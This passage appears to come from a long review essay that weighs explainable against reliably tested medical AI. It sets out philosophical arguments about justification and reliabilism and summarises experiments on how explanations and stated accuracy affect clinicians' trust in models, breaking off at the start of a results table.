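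Clinicians may also ignore a system that they can't understand. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a model's accuracy does not help patients until clinicians interpret the output and act on it, and that people are more likely to reject an algorithm they find opaque. A less accurate model could then do more good. In an invented example, an opaque model is right 95 percent of the time, but clinicians follow it in only half of cases and are right 80 percent of the time when they decide for themselves. Overall they are right in 87.5 percent of cases. If they followed a readable model with 92 percent accuracy in nine cases out of ten, they would be right in 90.8 percent. (The example assumes that they are no better than chance at choosing when to follow the model.)

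This is a prediction about behaviour, so a trial could test it. If patients did better with the opaque model, the argument would favour it. One might also say that clinicians who reject the better system should be trained to use it rather than given a worse one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer that even a prejudice against opaque systems, if it is common enough, gives designers a reason to build readable ones, because patients get no benefit from a system that nobody uses.

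To combine evidence properly, a clinician needs to know which facts went into the output and roughly how much each counted. The pneumonia model's curves show this, although doctors don't reason by adding up 46 curves. The argument therefore supports any kind of reasoning that a clinician can understand.

### Giving a justification

Doctors expect specialists to explain their conclusions. In 1983 William Swartout, a computer scientist who built an early system for explaining the advice of consulting programs, wrote that a doctor may ask a specialist whether he considered some factor, or how much a finding affected his conclusion. The specialist should be able to show that he used sound medical principles and knowledge, and Swartout thought that a program in the same role should be able to do so too.

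To study how radiologists convince one another, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed seven radiologists and six trainees interpreting 12 chest X-rays and explaining their conclusions to other practitioners. The speakers pointed to a region, which is all a heat map does, but they also described what they saw there in radiological terms, inferred a likely disease, and related it to the patient's circumstances and the next steps. For example, someone might point to a hazy patch, call it a ground-glass opacity, suggest an infection such as COVID and recommend a CT scan. Speakers also expressed uncertainty, mentioned alternatives and, when a listener needed it, explained how to recognise a sign. They gave even experienced listeners some information of every kind.

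Kaufman and Kirsh think that explanations built this way may be more useful and trustworthy, but they did not test any. They also recorded what radiologists say to persuade one another, which may differ from how the radiologists reached the diagnosis. Their study is therefore better evidence about what a justification should contain than about how a model should work.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement a good one. A completely accurate account of how the COVID network reached its answer would explain the answer without justifying it. A justification can also be good but insincere. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring imagine a manager who rejects a proposal because it would change his own role, but cites a lack of money. That is a good reason, but he would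 still reject the proposal if the money were available.

Opponents of Swartout's standard can say that a model's good record is enough to justify accepting its answers. A doctor who accepts an answer because the model was right in 97 percent of similar cases has a reason for doing so, though not one that comes from medical principles. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring take a middle position and propose combining approximate explanations with information about the system's designers, its training data, its reliability and where it is known to fail.

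A doctor who knows only the model's track record has a reason to accept most of its answers, but nothing to help her decide whether its answer for this patient is wrong. Swartout's questions about particular factors and findings are meant to help her decide. This argument comes closest to requiring reasoning that clinicians recognise, because they have to recognise the principles as sound. Even so, a program could apply those principles in a way no doctor would, provided doctors could check the result.

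*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reports a stricter view, held by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, that explanations in medical AI should be testable and tied to hypotheses about causes. Resembling a clinician's reasoning wouldn't be enough, since clinicians can be wrong about causes too.

### Reasons that doctors and patients can contest

Doctors answer for their decisions, and patients may refuse what their doctors propose. Mattioli and Pelillo describe a chain of trust in which the patient relies on the doctor and the doctor relies on the system. The patient is vulnerable, knows much less than the doctor, and often has to decide under pressure. They argue that the doctor therefore needs good grounds for relying on the system, and that an opaque model threatens the whole chain. They add that explanations must be faithful to the model.

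A doctor might tell a patient with asthma and pneumonia that a program estimates her risk of dying at 5 percent, so she can go home. With only that number, neither of them has anything to dispute. The doctor would have an obvious reason to object if he could see that asthma lowered the estimate, and the patient could correct her age if she saw that the program had it as 45 instead of 75.

This argument rests more on principles than on data, and some of the little evidence about what people want counts against it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study in which citizens' juries, made up of members of the public, considered how to trade accuracy against explanation. Participants were less likely to prioritise explanation in healthcare than in other settings. Their preferences don't settle what a doctor owes a patient, but they are evidence against the assumption that people want explanations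 most when their health is at stake.

People can also take responsibility for using something they can't explain. A doctor may order a blood test without knowing its chemistry, but she is still responsible for choosing a suitable test and acting sensibly on the result. A patient can agree to an operation because she understands its risks, benefits and alternatives, even if she couldn't follow the surgeon's reasoning. If she doubts a diagnosis, she can ask for a second opinion or another test.

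These are good objections to demanding a full account of how a model works. They are weaker without an independent test or time for one, because the patient and doctor then have little to examine except the reasons. Even then, the reasons need not follow a clinician's train of thought. Mattioli and Pelillo say that doctors need enough causal detail to justify a treatment, while patients need an everyday-language explanation that links their symptoms to causes they can understand. The asthma patient could challenge the decision to send her home if she knew which facts about her counted for or against it.

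## The case for trusting tested results in medicine

Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but they prescribe it anyway if trials have shown that it does. Alex John London thinks medicine should treat machine-learning models the same way. He argued in 2019 that careful testing matters more than explanation when people know little about the underlying causes, which is often true in medicine.

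### Treatments that came before theories

London starts from the expectation that experts can explain their advice. Structural engineers can do this because they know which features of a site, a material and a design determine whether a bridge will stand, and they can calculate how it will behave under load accurately enough to be useful.

Many diseases have uncertain causes, and many drugs work in ways that doctors don't fully understand. Researchers usually have a theory of why a drug should work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there.

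Doctors have treated patients effectively without knowing why the treatments worked. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it helps.

London finds support in Aristotle, who contrasted healers with only experience and people with only theory. The experienced healer knows that eating chicken keeps people healthy, but not why. The theorist knows that lean meat is healthy, but if he doesn't know which meats are lean, he can't tell a patient what to eat. A complete physician knows both and can explain that chicken is healthy because it is lean. But if someone could have only one kind of knowledge, Aristotle would choose the healer's, because success depends on getting the particular case right.

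Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another study, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

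London concludes that requiring every medical model to be explainable could lead to deaths. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and an opaque model detects 95 percent of them while a readable one detects 92 percent. The readable model would miss 300 more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the missed cases.

He doesn't think a high score on held-out cases is enough. He wants models restricted to the tasks they have been validated for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular uses. He also wants developers to test a model on data from varied settings and look for the conditions under which it fails. A trial should then compare patient outcomes under the model with those under current care, and someone should keep checking the model's accuracy after hospitals adopt it.

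The argument applies only where the opaque model is more accurate. According to Theunissen and Browning (2022) in *Putting explainable AI in context*, Cynthia Rudin holds that developers can in principle replace any opaque model with a readable one. The readable pneumonia model, for example, was no less accurate than the opaque one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) answer in *Justifiability and AI* that an equally good readable model can be very hard to find, especially for text and images, and sometimes may not exist. A hospital therefore has to find out for each task whether it faces London's choice between accuracy and readability.

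His historical examples are good reasons to believe a test over a theory when the two conflict, but they don't show that an explanation adds nothing to a test. They also concern theories of why a treatment ought to work, which have a poor record. Some clinical knowledge is more reliable. The belief that pneumonia shows in the lungs, and not in a metal marker beside them, is much safer than the theory behind radical mastectomy ever was. A doctor who distrusts a model for reading the marker is therefore not making the same mistake as the surgeons who trusted that theory.

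### Reliability as a justification

London's argument is practical, but a theory of knowledge leads to a similar conclusion. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called reliabilism, doesn't require the believer to understand the process. A woman who recognises her brother's face is justified in believing that he has come in, although she doesn't know how her brain recognises faces.

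Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the view to computer simulations. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, a position they call computational reliabilism. A simulation may run through more steps than any person could check, so if justification required checking them, nobody could justifiably believe the result. Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if the machine is reliable and didn't make today's cup by luck.

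Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman in one respect. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking it reliable, and for trusting the methods they used to check it. For example, a simulation that needs random starting positions is no good if its random-number generator produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Their stricter standard suits hospitals better. If a doctor followed an untested model on a hunch and the model happened to be reliable, the doctor might be justified under the simplest version of Goldman's theory, but not under theirs.

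Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy, and argue that staff can justifiably believe its results if it is reliable. They take over four signs of reliability from Durán and Formanek. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Sign of reliability | What it involves | Example for the dosing system |
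|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with data from the world | Its doses agree with worked calculations and with patients' outcomes |
| Robustness | Checking whether a result depends on one way of building the model | Several differently built models recommend similar doses |
| History of implementations | Learning which techniques have succeeded or failed before | Its designers avoid the software faults that made the Therac-25 radiation machine overdose patients |
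| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the assumptions and results | Oncologists review the range of doses it can recommend |

These signs differ in strength. Durán and Formanek put more weight on verification and validation, which rest on mathematics, than on expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. Robustness may support some of a model's results more than others. In their example, two differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, but differed by 5 to 10 percent on how much of the population it would affect.

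Durán and Jongsma give experts a larger role, because medicine depends on them so heavily, and add transparency as a further sign of reliability. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that their paper says reliabilism doesn't require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability. Their argument depends on the first claim. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the most prominent worries their commentators shared was about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

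They also argue that explanation tools can't overcome opacity, because the tools are opaque themselves. A doctor who relies on a heat map has to trust the program that drew it as well as the model it describes. But by a reliabilist's own standard, an opaque tool is acceptable if it is reliable, so trust in heat maps should depend on whether tests have shown them to be faithful to the model, not on whether they are opaque.

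### A high score that justifies nothing

A model can do well on a test without being reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had evidently learned a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

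Durán nevertheless denies that the network justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, because it analysed faces without drawing on what people know about crime, including its social causes and the laws that define it. He therefore considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. He also looks for evidence that the model was built using sound scientific knowledge and that other researchers have scrutinised it through debate and replication.

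His verdict on the network is surely right, but his reason for it is that a model must fit accepted knowledge before its results count. Experts must then judge whether the way the model works makes sense, which is part of what reliabilism seemed to avoid. A stricter reliabilist could instead reject the network by testing it further. The photographs of convicted or wanted people may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to crime, just as X-rays from two hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease, and testing the network on pictures from a new source might have revealed this.

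Durán leaves room for models that start with no theory. He describes how BenevolentAI, a system that draws on biomedical data and research papers, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. In his view, if a version with no biological knowledge built in had suggested the same drug, researchers should not have taken the suggestion at face value, but they could later have justified believing it by relating it to what they knew about the disease and running clinical trials. London would presumably agree that the trials were needed.

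### What moved a decision and what justifies it

Babic and colleagues think that people who demand explanations from models often ask for motivating reasons, the ones that led to a decision, when they need normative reasons, the ones that support it. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and expects the blood service to test for it. His reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

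Explanation methods are supposed to provide something like a motivating reason. LIME, a widely used method, builds a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. A man who was refused a loan might learn from it that a higher income would have changed the result, but the simple model built for the next applicant could be quite different. Babic and colleagues call such an explanation a rationalisation. It isn't a normative reason either, because it doesn't depend on whether the refusal was fair.

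They would rather review a model's decisions the way an appeal court reviews a trial. An American appeal judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. Even if she suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, she assesses the reasons he wrote down and doesn't try to find out what he was thinking.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. They imagine a simple, open rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understands the rule will trust it less. Researchers still don't fully know how paracetamol works, but people trust it because it has been through trials and they trust the agencies that approve drugs. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust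 a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

To show what a justification has to address, Babic and colleagues describe a program that ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. It gives the first 50 places to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the rest to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. A list of the features that lowered his score wouldn't answer his complaint. Someone would have to defend the ranking by moral principles, such as giving kidneys to those who will benefit most and disregarding race, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Babic and colleagues think people have an especially strong claim to a justification when a decision distributes something scarce, like medical care. For some less sensitive decisions, providing one on request might be enough.

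The red sports car can also be used to argue for transparency. People can object to the penalty because they can read the rule. If an opaque model had learned the same penalty, a review comparing its decisions across age, race and health would probably have missed it, since nobody would think to group patients by the cars they drive.

The appeal court has a similar weakness. In a close case, more than one ruling may be defensible, and a judge who always chooses the one that favours the police can give good reasons every time. No single opinion would reveal the bias, though a count of his rulings might. The judge also has to write and sign his reasons, whereas people may have to construct a justification for a model that offers none, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people can construct false ones.

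Being able to justify a model's decision matters more for allocating treatment than for diagnosis. Whether a patient should get a kidney is partly a moral question, but whether he has pneumonia is a question of fact. The reasons for a diagnosis are evidence that he has the disease, such as a finding on his scan or the model's record with similar patients. Whether to trust a model's diagnosis therefore depends almost entirely on how reliable the model is.

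### Drugs stay the same, but models and patients may not

Aspirin acts in the body as it did a century ago, but Véliz and colleagues object that many algorithms change as they receive new information, so old evidence may no longer apply to them. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, adds that hospital staff may not notice an update, and that a model that is always changing is hard to validate. A hospital can deal with this by using a fixed version and requiring new tests before it accepts a new one.

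Keeping the model unchanged doesn't help if its surroundings change, though. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. Patients from one postal district live near a toxic factory and have more severe cancers, so when a scan is unclear, the algorithm assumes their cancer is severe and is usually right. Suppose 80 of every 100 such patients had severe cancer while the factory was open, but only 20 do five years after it closes. The same algorithm then gives 80 false diagnoses per 100 patients instead of 20.

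Doctors may not notice such overtreatment, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed stays well and the operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal it, and that the signs of reliability on Durán and Jongsma's list can't. This objection applies less to London's proposal, since he asks for repeated checks and for trials that measure patients' outcomes. But an explanation would help too, because doctors who knew that the algorithm used the postal district would have reason to reconsider its diagnoses as soon as the factory closed.

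Fixed products can also fail when the people who use them change. Pulse oximeters measure blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Theunissen and Browning recount that researchers had tested the devices in a predominantly white community, and that a 2020 study found they often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin. Drugs and models therefore differ in degree. A model is more likely to rely on local facts, such as a factory or a hospital's habits, so it needs new tests more often and in each new place.

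Durán uses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, to make the same point about place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This is a good reason not to rely on its American record in those countries, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

### Doctors who can answer questions

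Doctors' reasoning is often opaque too. London points out that they adjust treatments for age, sex and other illnesses in ways that go beyond the evidence from trials. It may be unclear what information a doctor used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same conclusion. He adds that people can test and improve a computer model more easily than a doctor's judgement. Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain and still take responsibility for the results.

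Beger replies that a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons, challenge them and hold her to account. Patients can now question chatbots too. A chatbot's answers don't always reflect how it reached a conclusion, but people also make up reasons after the fact. However, a doctor has to defend her decision to others and can lose her licence. A model can't take responsibility in this way, so someone has to do so on its behalf.

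That person needs to know something about the model. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. A model then predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to have it. They couldn't tell her how the model had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it used or when it had last been evaluated. Only the question about factors concerns how the model reaches its predictions. Ordinary records of its development and testing would have answered the others.

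The patient also had to decide whether a lower risk of cancer was worth more misery, and she couldn't learn that from an accuracy score. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque recommendation may hide a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify acting on it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should rank several suitable treatments and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. But a ranking already includes some view of what matters most. Predicting survival and side effects separately would be better, because researchers could test each prediction and the patient could decide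 how much weight to give it.

### From an average to one patient

A model that performs well on average may not perform well for a particular patient. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that performance scores summarise past cases whose right answers are known. A doctor can't determine from these scores whether to rely on the model now, and if she already knew the right answer, she wouldn't need the model. In their version of reliabilism, reliability is a property of a process, not of any single result.

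An objection to all evidence from other patients would also rule out clinical reasoning. A white patch on an X-ray is evidence of pneumonia because of what doctors have found in earlier patients. It is harder to choose the right patients for comparison. Suppose a model is right about 873 of 900 patients who have never had lung surgery, but only 60 of 100 who have. Its overall accuracy is 93.3 percent, but a doctor whose patient has had lung surgery should expect it to be right 60 percent of the time. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. People can describe the process behind a belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description.

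Hospitals can publish results for narrower groups, but these contain fewer tested cases, and some patients won't fit any group. If a patient has an implant that never appeared in the test data, the doctor has no relevant record to consult and must consider whether the implant could have affected the result. A faithful account of what the model used would help the doctor more than a more precise accuracy figure.

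### Explanations from institutions

Theunissen and Browning think that neither accuracy scores nor explanations of single decisions give medical staff enough reason to rely on a model. They propose "institutional explanations", in which the organisations that design and deploy a model explain why it is suitable for a particular use. These would describe the training data, how clinicians contributed to the design, the values behind the choice of measures and thresholds, the model's results in practice, and the plans for auditing it. Doctors using a network that recognises skin cancer, for example, should know that most of its training pictures showed light skin, so that they are careful about using it for patients with darker skin.

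Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why results in practice matter. Its developers trained it on sharp, well-lit and centred images, and it was about 90 percent accurate. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system did much worse on these or couldn't read them, and it became a burden to nurses. Explaining its individual decisions would not have solved this problem, but a trial in a working clinic could have revealed it before the system was widely used.

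Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients sign a consent form before surgery because they already trust medicine's long training, licensing and peer oversight, not because the form persuades them. Similarly, a score or heat map means little to staff who have no reason to trust the people behind the model.

Medicine has earned trust partly by letting outsiders examine doctors, whereas a company explaining its own product has an incentive to sound reassuring. A well-written explanation, like a polished interface, could lead people to trust a model just as much even if it got worse. An institution's explanation should therefore include facts that others can check, such as the model's results at named hospitals and the date of its last audit.

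### What both sides accept

Neither side in this debate would normally let a hospital rely on an unvalidated model. Caruana and colleagues, who want doctors to be able to read and correct a model, tested theirs on held-out patients, and London would allow an opaque model only for tasks on which it has passed tests. An emergency can make this rule hard to follow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think that using it then was arguably no riskier than relying on hearsay and unreviewed studies. They think it was no longer acceptable to keep using it without independent tests eight months later, when doctors knew more and both the virus and the patients had changed.

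Both sides also refuse to treat a plausible explanation as proof. London cites radical mastectomy as a warning, and Caruana and colleagues caution against reading the curves in their own model as causal. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of research and clinical practice, notes that methods such as LIME can give information about a model's prediction without establishing a biological mechanism.

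## What experiments show about people's trust

People may trust a model for reasons unrelated to whether it deserves trust. If an explanation raises people's trust, the increase isn't evidence that the trust is warranted unless the experiment also varies the model's quality or compares cases the model gets right with cases it gets wrong.

Some experiments record only stated trust, which is how much people say they trust the model. Others record reliance, which is how far people follow it. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

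$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

If someone first estimates 40 percent, sees that the model estimates 80 percent and settles on 70 percent, the weight is 0.75, because she moved 30 of the 40 points toward the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she copied it. Copying a model is a mistake when it is wrong, so a few experiments also measure appropriate reliance, which is whether people follow the model when it is better than they are and ignore it when it is worse.

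It also matters whether participants have anything to lose, since someone who rates an imaginary model in a survey isn't vulnerable to its mistakes.

### Doctors, students and heat maps

Han and colleagues tested whether trust depends more on an explanation's faithfulness or on its alignment. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to tell male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. To control who counted as an expert, they taught only the students to tell the sexes apart and taught both groups to recognise a viceroy. They taught neither group about X-rays, which the doctors already understood.

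Each task had four images. Participants classified each image and then saw a map of the areas that had supposedly influenced a model. Beside the map was a score for its faithfulness, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants then imagined advising a company or regulator and chose one of five answers, from rejecting the model (−2) to recommending it (+2). The experiment therefore measured stated trust, with nothing at stake. Han and colleagues had invented the models and drawn the maps, but they told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97 percent accurate.

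The table shows how many points each property of the map added to the average answer. Asterisks mark the differences that Han and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

| Group and task | Alignment, if map faithful | Alignment, if map unfaithful | Faithfulness, if map aligned | Faithfulness, if map unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
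| Students, butterfly sex (experts) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

Experts' trust rose with alignment. On the viceroy task, where all participants were experts, alignment again added 0.95 to 1.63 points and faithfulness made little difference. Laypeople's trust tended to rise with faithfulness, but only one of their four differences was significant, and it wasn't on the X-rays. Their preference may not reflect any special insight. For example, one student used the score for the lungs because they couldn't tell whether the map had marked the right place.

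The area a map marks should matter to experts only if the map is faithful, and a map with a score of 0.05 shows almost nothing about the model. Doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when such a map marked the diseased area, about 60 percent of the effect of a faithful map. So if an inaccurate map happens to cover the lung, a doctor might accept a network that relies on a hospital's marker. These doctors had a warning beside the map, but Han and colleagues knew of no simple measure of faithfulness and had to devise the score themselves, so doctors who use real maps will often have no warning.

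The sample was small, and the printed statistics contain some apparent errors. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36. That gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The asterisks marking significant results match 0.0014. At 0.0001, several results would lose their asterisks, including the doctors' 1.11 points. The appendix also lists nearly identical test statistics for the doctors' X-ray results and one group's viceroy results, although the averages differ, which looks like a copying error. The 0.82 points that faithfulness added for doctors narrowly missed significance, so a larger study might find that doctors pay some attention to it.

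Han and colleagues also asked whether participants would prefer a more accurate or a more interpretable model in medicine. Of 21 doctors, 6 chose accuracy, 3 chose interpretability and 12 said it depended. Some of the 12 thought accuracy mattered more where medical knowledge is limited, which is close to London's view.

### Stated accuracy and observed results

Han and colleagues gave every model the same accuracy, so their experiment can't show how much accuracy affects trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) varied it. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on held-out data,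 and others saw no figure. All of them saw the same predictions, and halfway through they learned that the model had been right 80 percent of the time so far.

People who had read a higher accuracy figure for the model switched to its prediction more often and reported more trust. The effect was smaller once they had seen the model's results. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy made little or no difference after people had seen the model get only 55 percent right, but it still mattered after they had seen it get everything right. In a third experiment, the accuracy people observed affected their trust whatever the stated accuracy was. People seemed to compare the model's results with their own and trust it more if it had done better.

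Yin and colleagues measured stated trust and reliance, but their main results don't show whether people relied on the model at the right times. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference. This is slight evidence that experiments without rewards give credible results, though Yin and colleagues caution that life-or-death decisions might be different.

Trust that responds to observed accuracy is at least partly warranted, because it would fall if the model got worse. Whether trust in a stated accuracy is warranted depends on whether the figure is true and applies to the cases at hand, and people can be surprisingly undemanding about the figure. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that, in a deception-detection task, stating any accuracy made people trust the machine's predictions more than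 stating none. This held even for 50 percent, which is no better than chance when there are two equally likely answers. The effect almost disappeared when participants also saw the 50 percent expressed as a frequency. However, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could help people understand a stated accuracy without necessarily improving how they relied on the system.

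*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) directly compared the effects of accuracy and explanation. It used classifiers with accuracies of 3, 76 and 97 percent, and varied how faithful their explanations were. It measured reliance by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. People relied more on every system with a more accurate classifier than on any system with a less accurate one, whatever the explanations. Stated trust in the most accurate classifier averaged 2.7 with both the more faithful and the less faithful explanations, so users apparently didn't notice or didn't mind the difference.

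*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger comparison, two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date, first alone and then with a model that was about 79 percent accurate. Some saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each estimate what the couple had done, and others got both the chart and this feedback, or neither. Participants could earn a bonus of up to five dollars for accurate estimates.

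Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by only 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and this effect was not reliable. Combining the two did not strengthen the effect of either.

Yet the extra reliance did little to improve accuracy. Learning the outcomes significantly reduced people's errors in only one of the two experiments. It made them more likely to go beyond the model's estimate (21 percent of the time, up from 8) and more likely to move away from it (7 percent, up from 3). They often moved away after following the model and finding that their own first estimate had been better. A model with 79 percent accuracy is wrong about one time in five, so one bad result is little reason to move away from its next estimate. People who saw the model's record didn't become much better at judging when to follow it.

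### Clinicians and explanations in their own terms

Explanations may matter more to dermatologists, who have a professional view of how to recognise skin cancer, than to people with no professional view of how to predict a second date. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses features dermatologists already know, such as grey patterns and thick branching lines. Fourteen dermatologists marked these features in 3,611 images, and the researchers trained the model to detect them. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features of melanoma, and it names the features and outlines them on the image. Since the diagnosis follows from the features, the list accurately explains that last step, but not how the network detected each feature.

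In one trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with a model's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations too. Their accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 66.2 percent alone, 72.3 percent with the diagnoses and 73.2 percent with the explanations added. The last increase was not statistically significant.

When the clinicians in the trial saw explanations, their average stated trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. Averaging the percentage changes for individual images gives a rise of 17.5 percent, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. If a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100 and −50 percent. These average to a 25 percent rise, even though the average score is unchanged.

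Clinicians also relied on the model slightly more with explanations, agreeing with 79.5 percent of its diagnoses, compared with 77.1 percent without them. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 percent. That change was not significant, but agreement should have fallen if explanations had helped clinicians judge when to trust the model. No patient's care depended on the answers, and the participants' reward was credit as collaborators on the paper.

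Chanda and colleagues also checked whether clinicians trusted the model more when its reasons matched their own, which the clinicians had chosen from the same list of features when they worked alone. Where clinician and model agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and shared reasons was only 0.09. It was 0.23 for melanomas and slightly negative for harmless moles, perhaps because the model often called those "melanoma simulators", a description that many clinicians rejected. Agreement on the diagnosis was much more strongly linked to trust, which averaged 7.6 when clinicians agreed with the model and 4.8 when they didn't.

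A later version did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a more accurate model and showed only its most confident explanation. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 percent with diagnoses alone to 82.7 percent with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers tracked eye movements instead of asking about trust, so we can't tell whether trust contributed to the improvement. The dermatologists also saw the same images twice, always with explanations the second time, and may have benefited from the second look.

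More explanation can also make doctors less accurate. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast images with a model that was 81 percent accurate. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the model's diagnosis, then also its probabilities, then the location of any tumour, and finally separate high- and low-confidence estimates of that location. They examined ten images at each stage.

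The clinicians were more accurate with the model than without it at every stage. But their accuracy was highest, at about 74 percent, when they saw the diagnosis alone, and about 7 points lower at each of the two stages that showed the tumour's location. Their stated trust started at about 3 on a five-point scale and did not change significantly as the explanations grew. At the last stage they agreed with the model less, took longer and found it harder to understand. All of them went through the stages in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of this. Rezaeian and colleagues measured stated trust, agreement and accuracy, but not whether clinicians relied on the model at the right times. They note that the experiment involved no real patients and none of the stress of high-stakes decisions.

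In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance together. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The model compared parts of each image with parts of earlier images, so its explanation amounted to "this looks like a 30-week foetus". To measure appropriate reliance, they counted how often participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was not more accurate.

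| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
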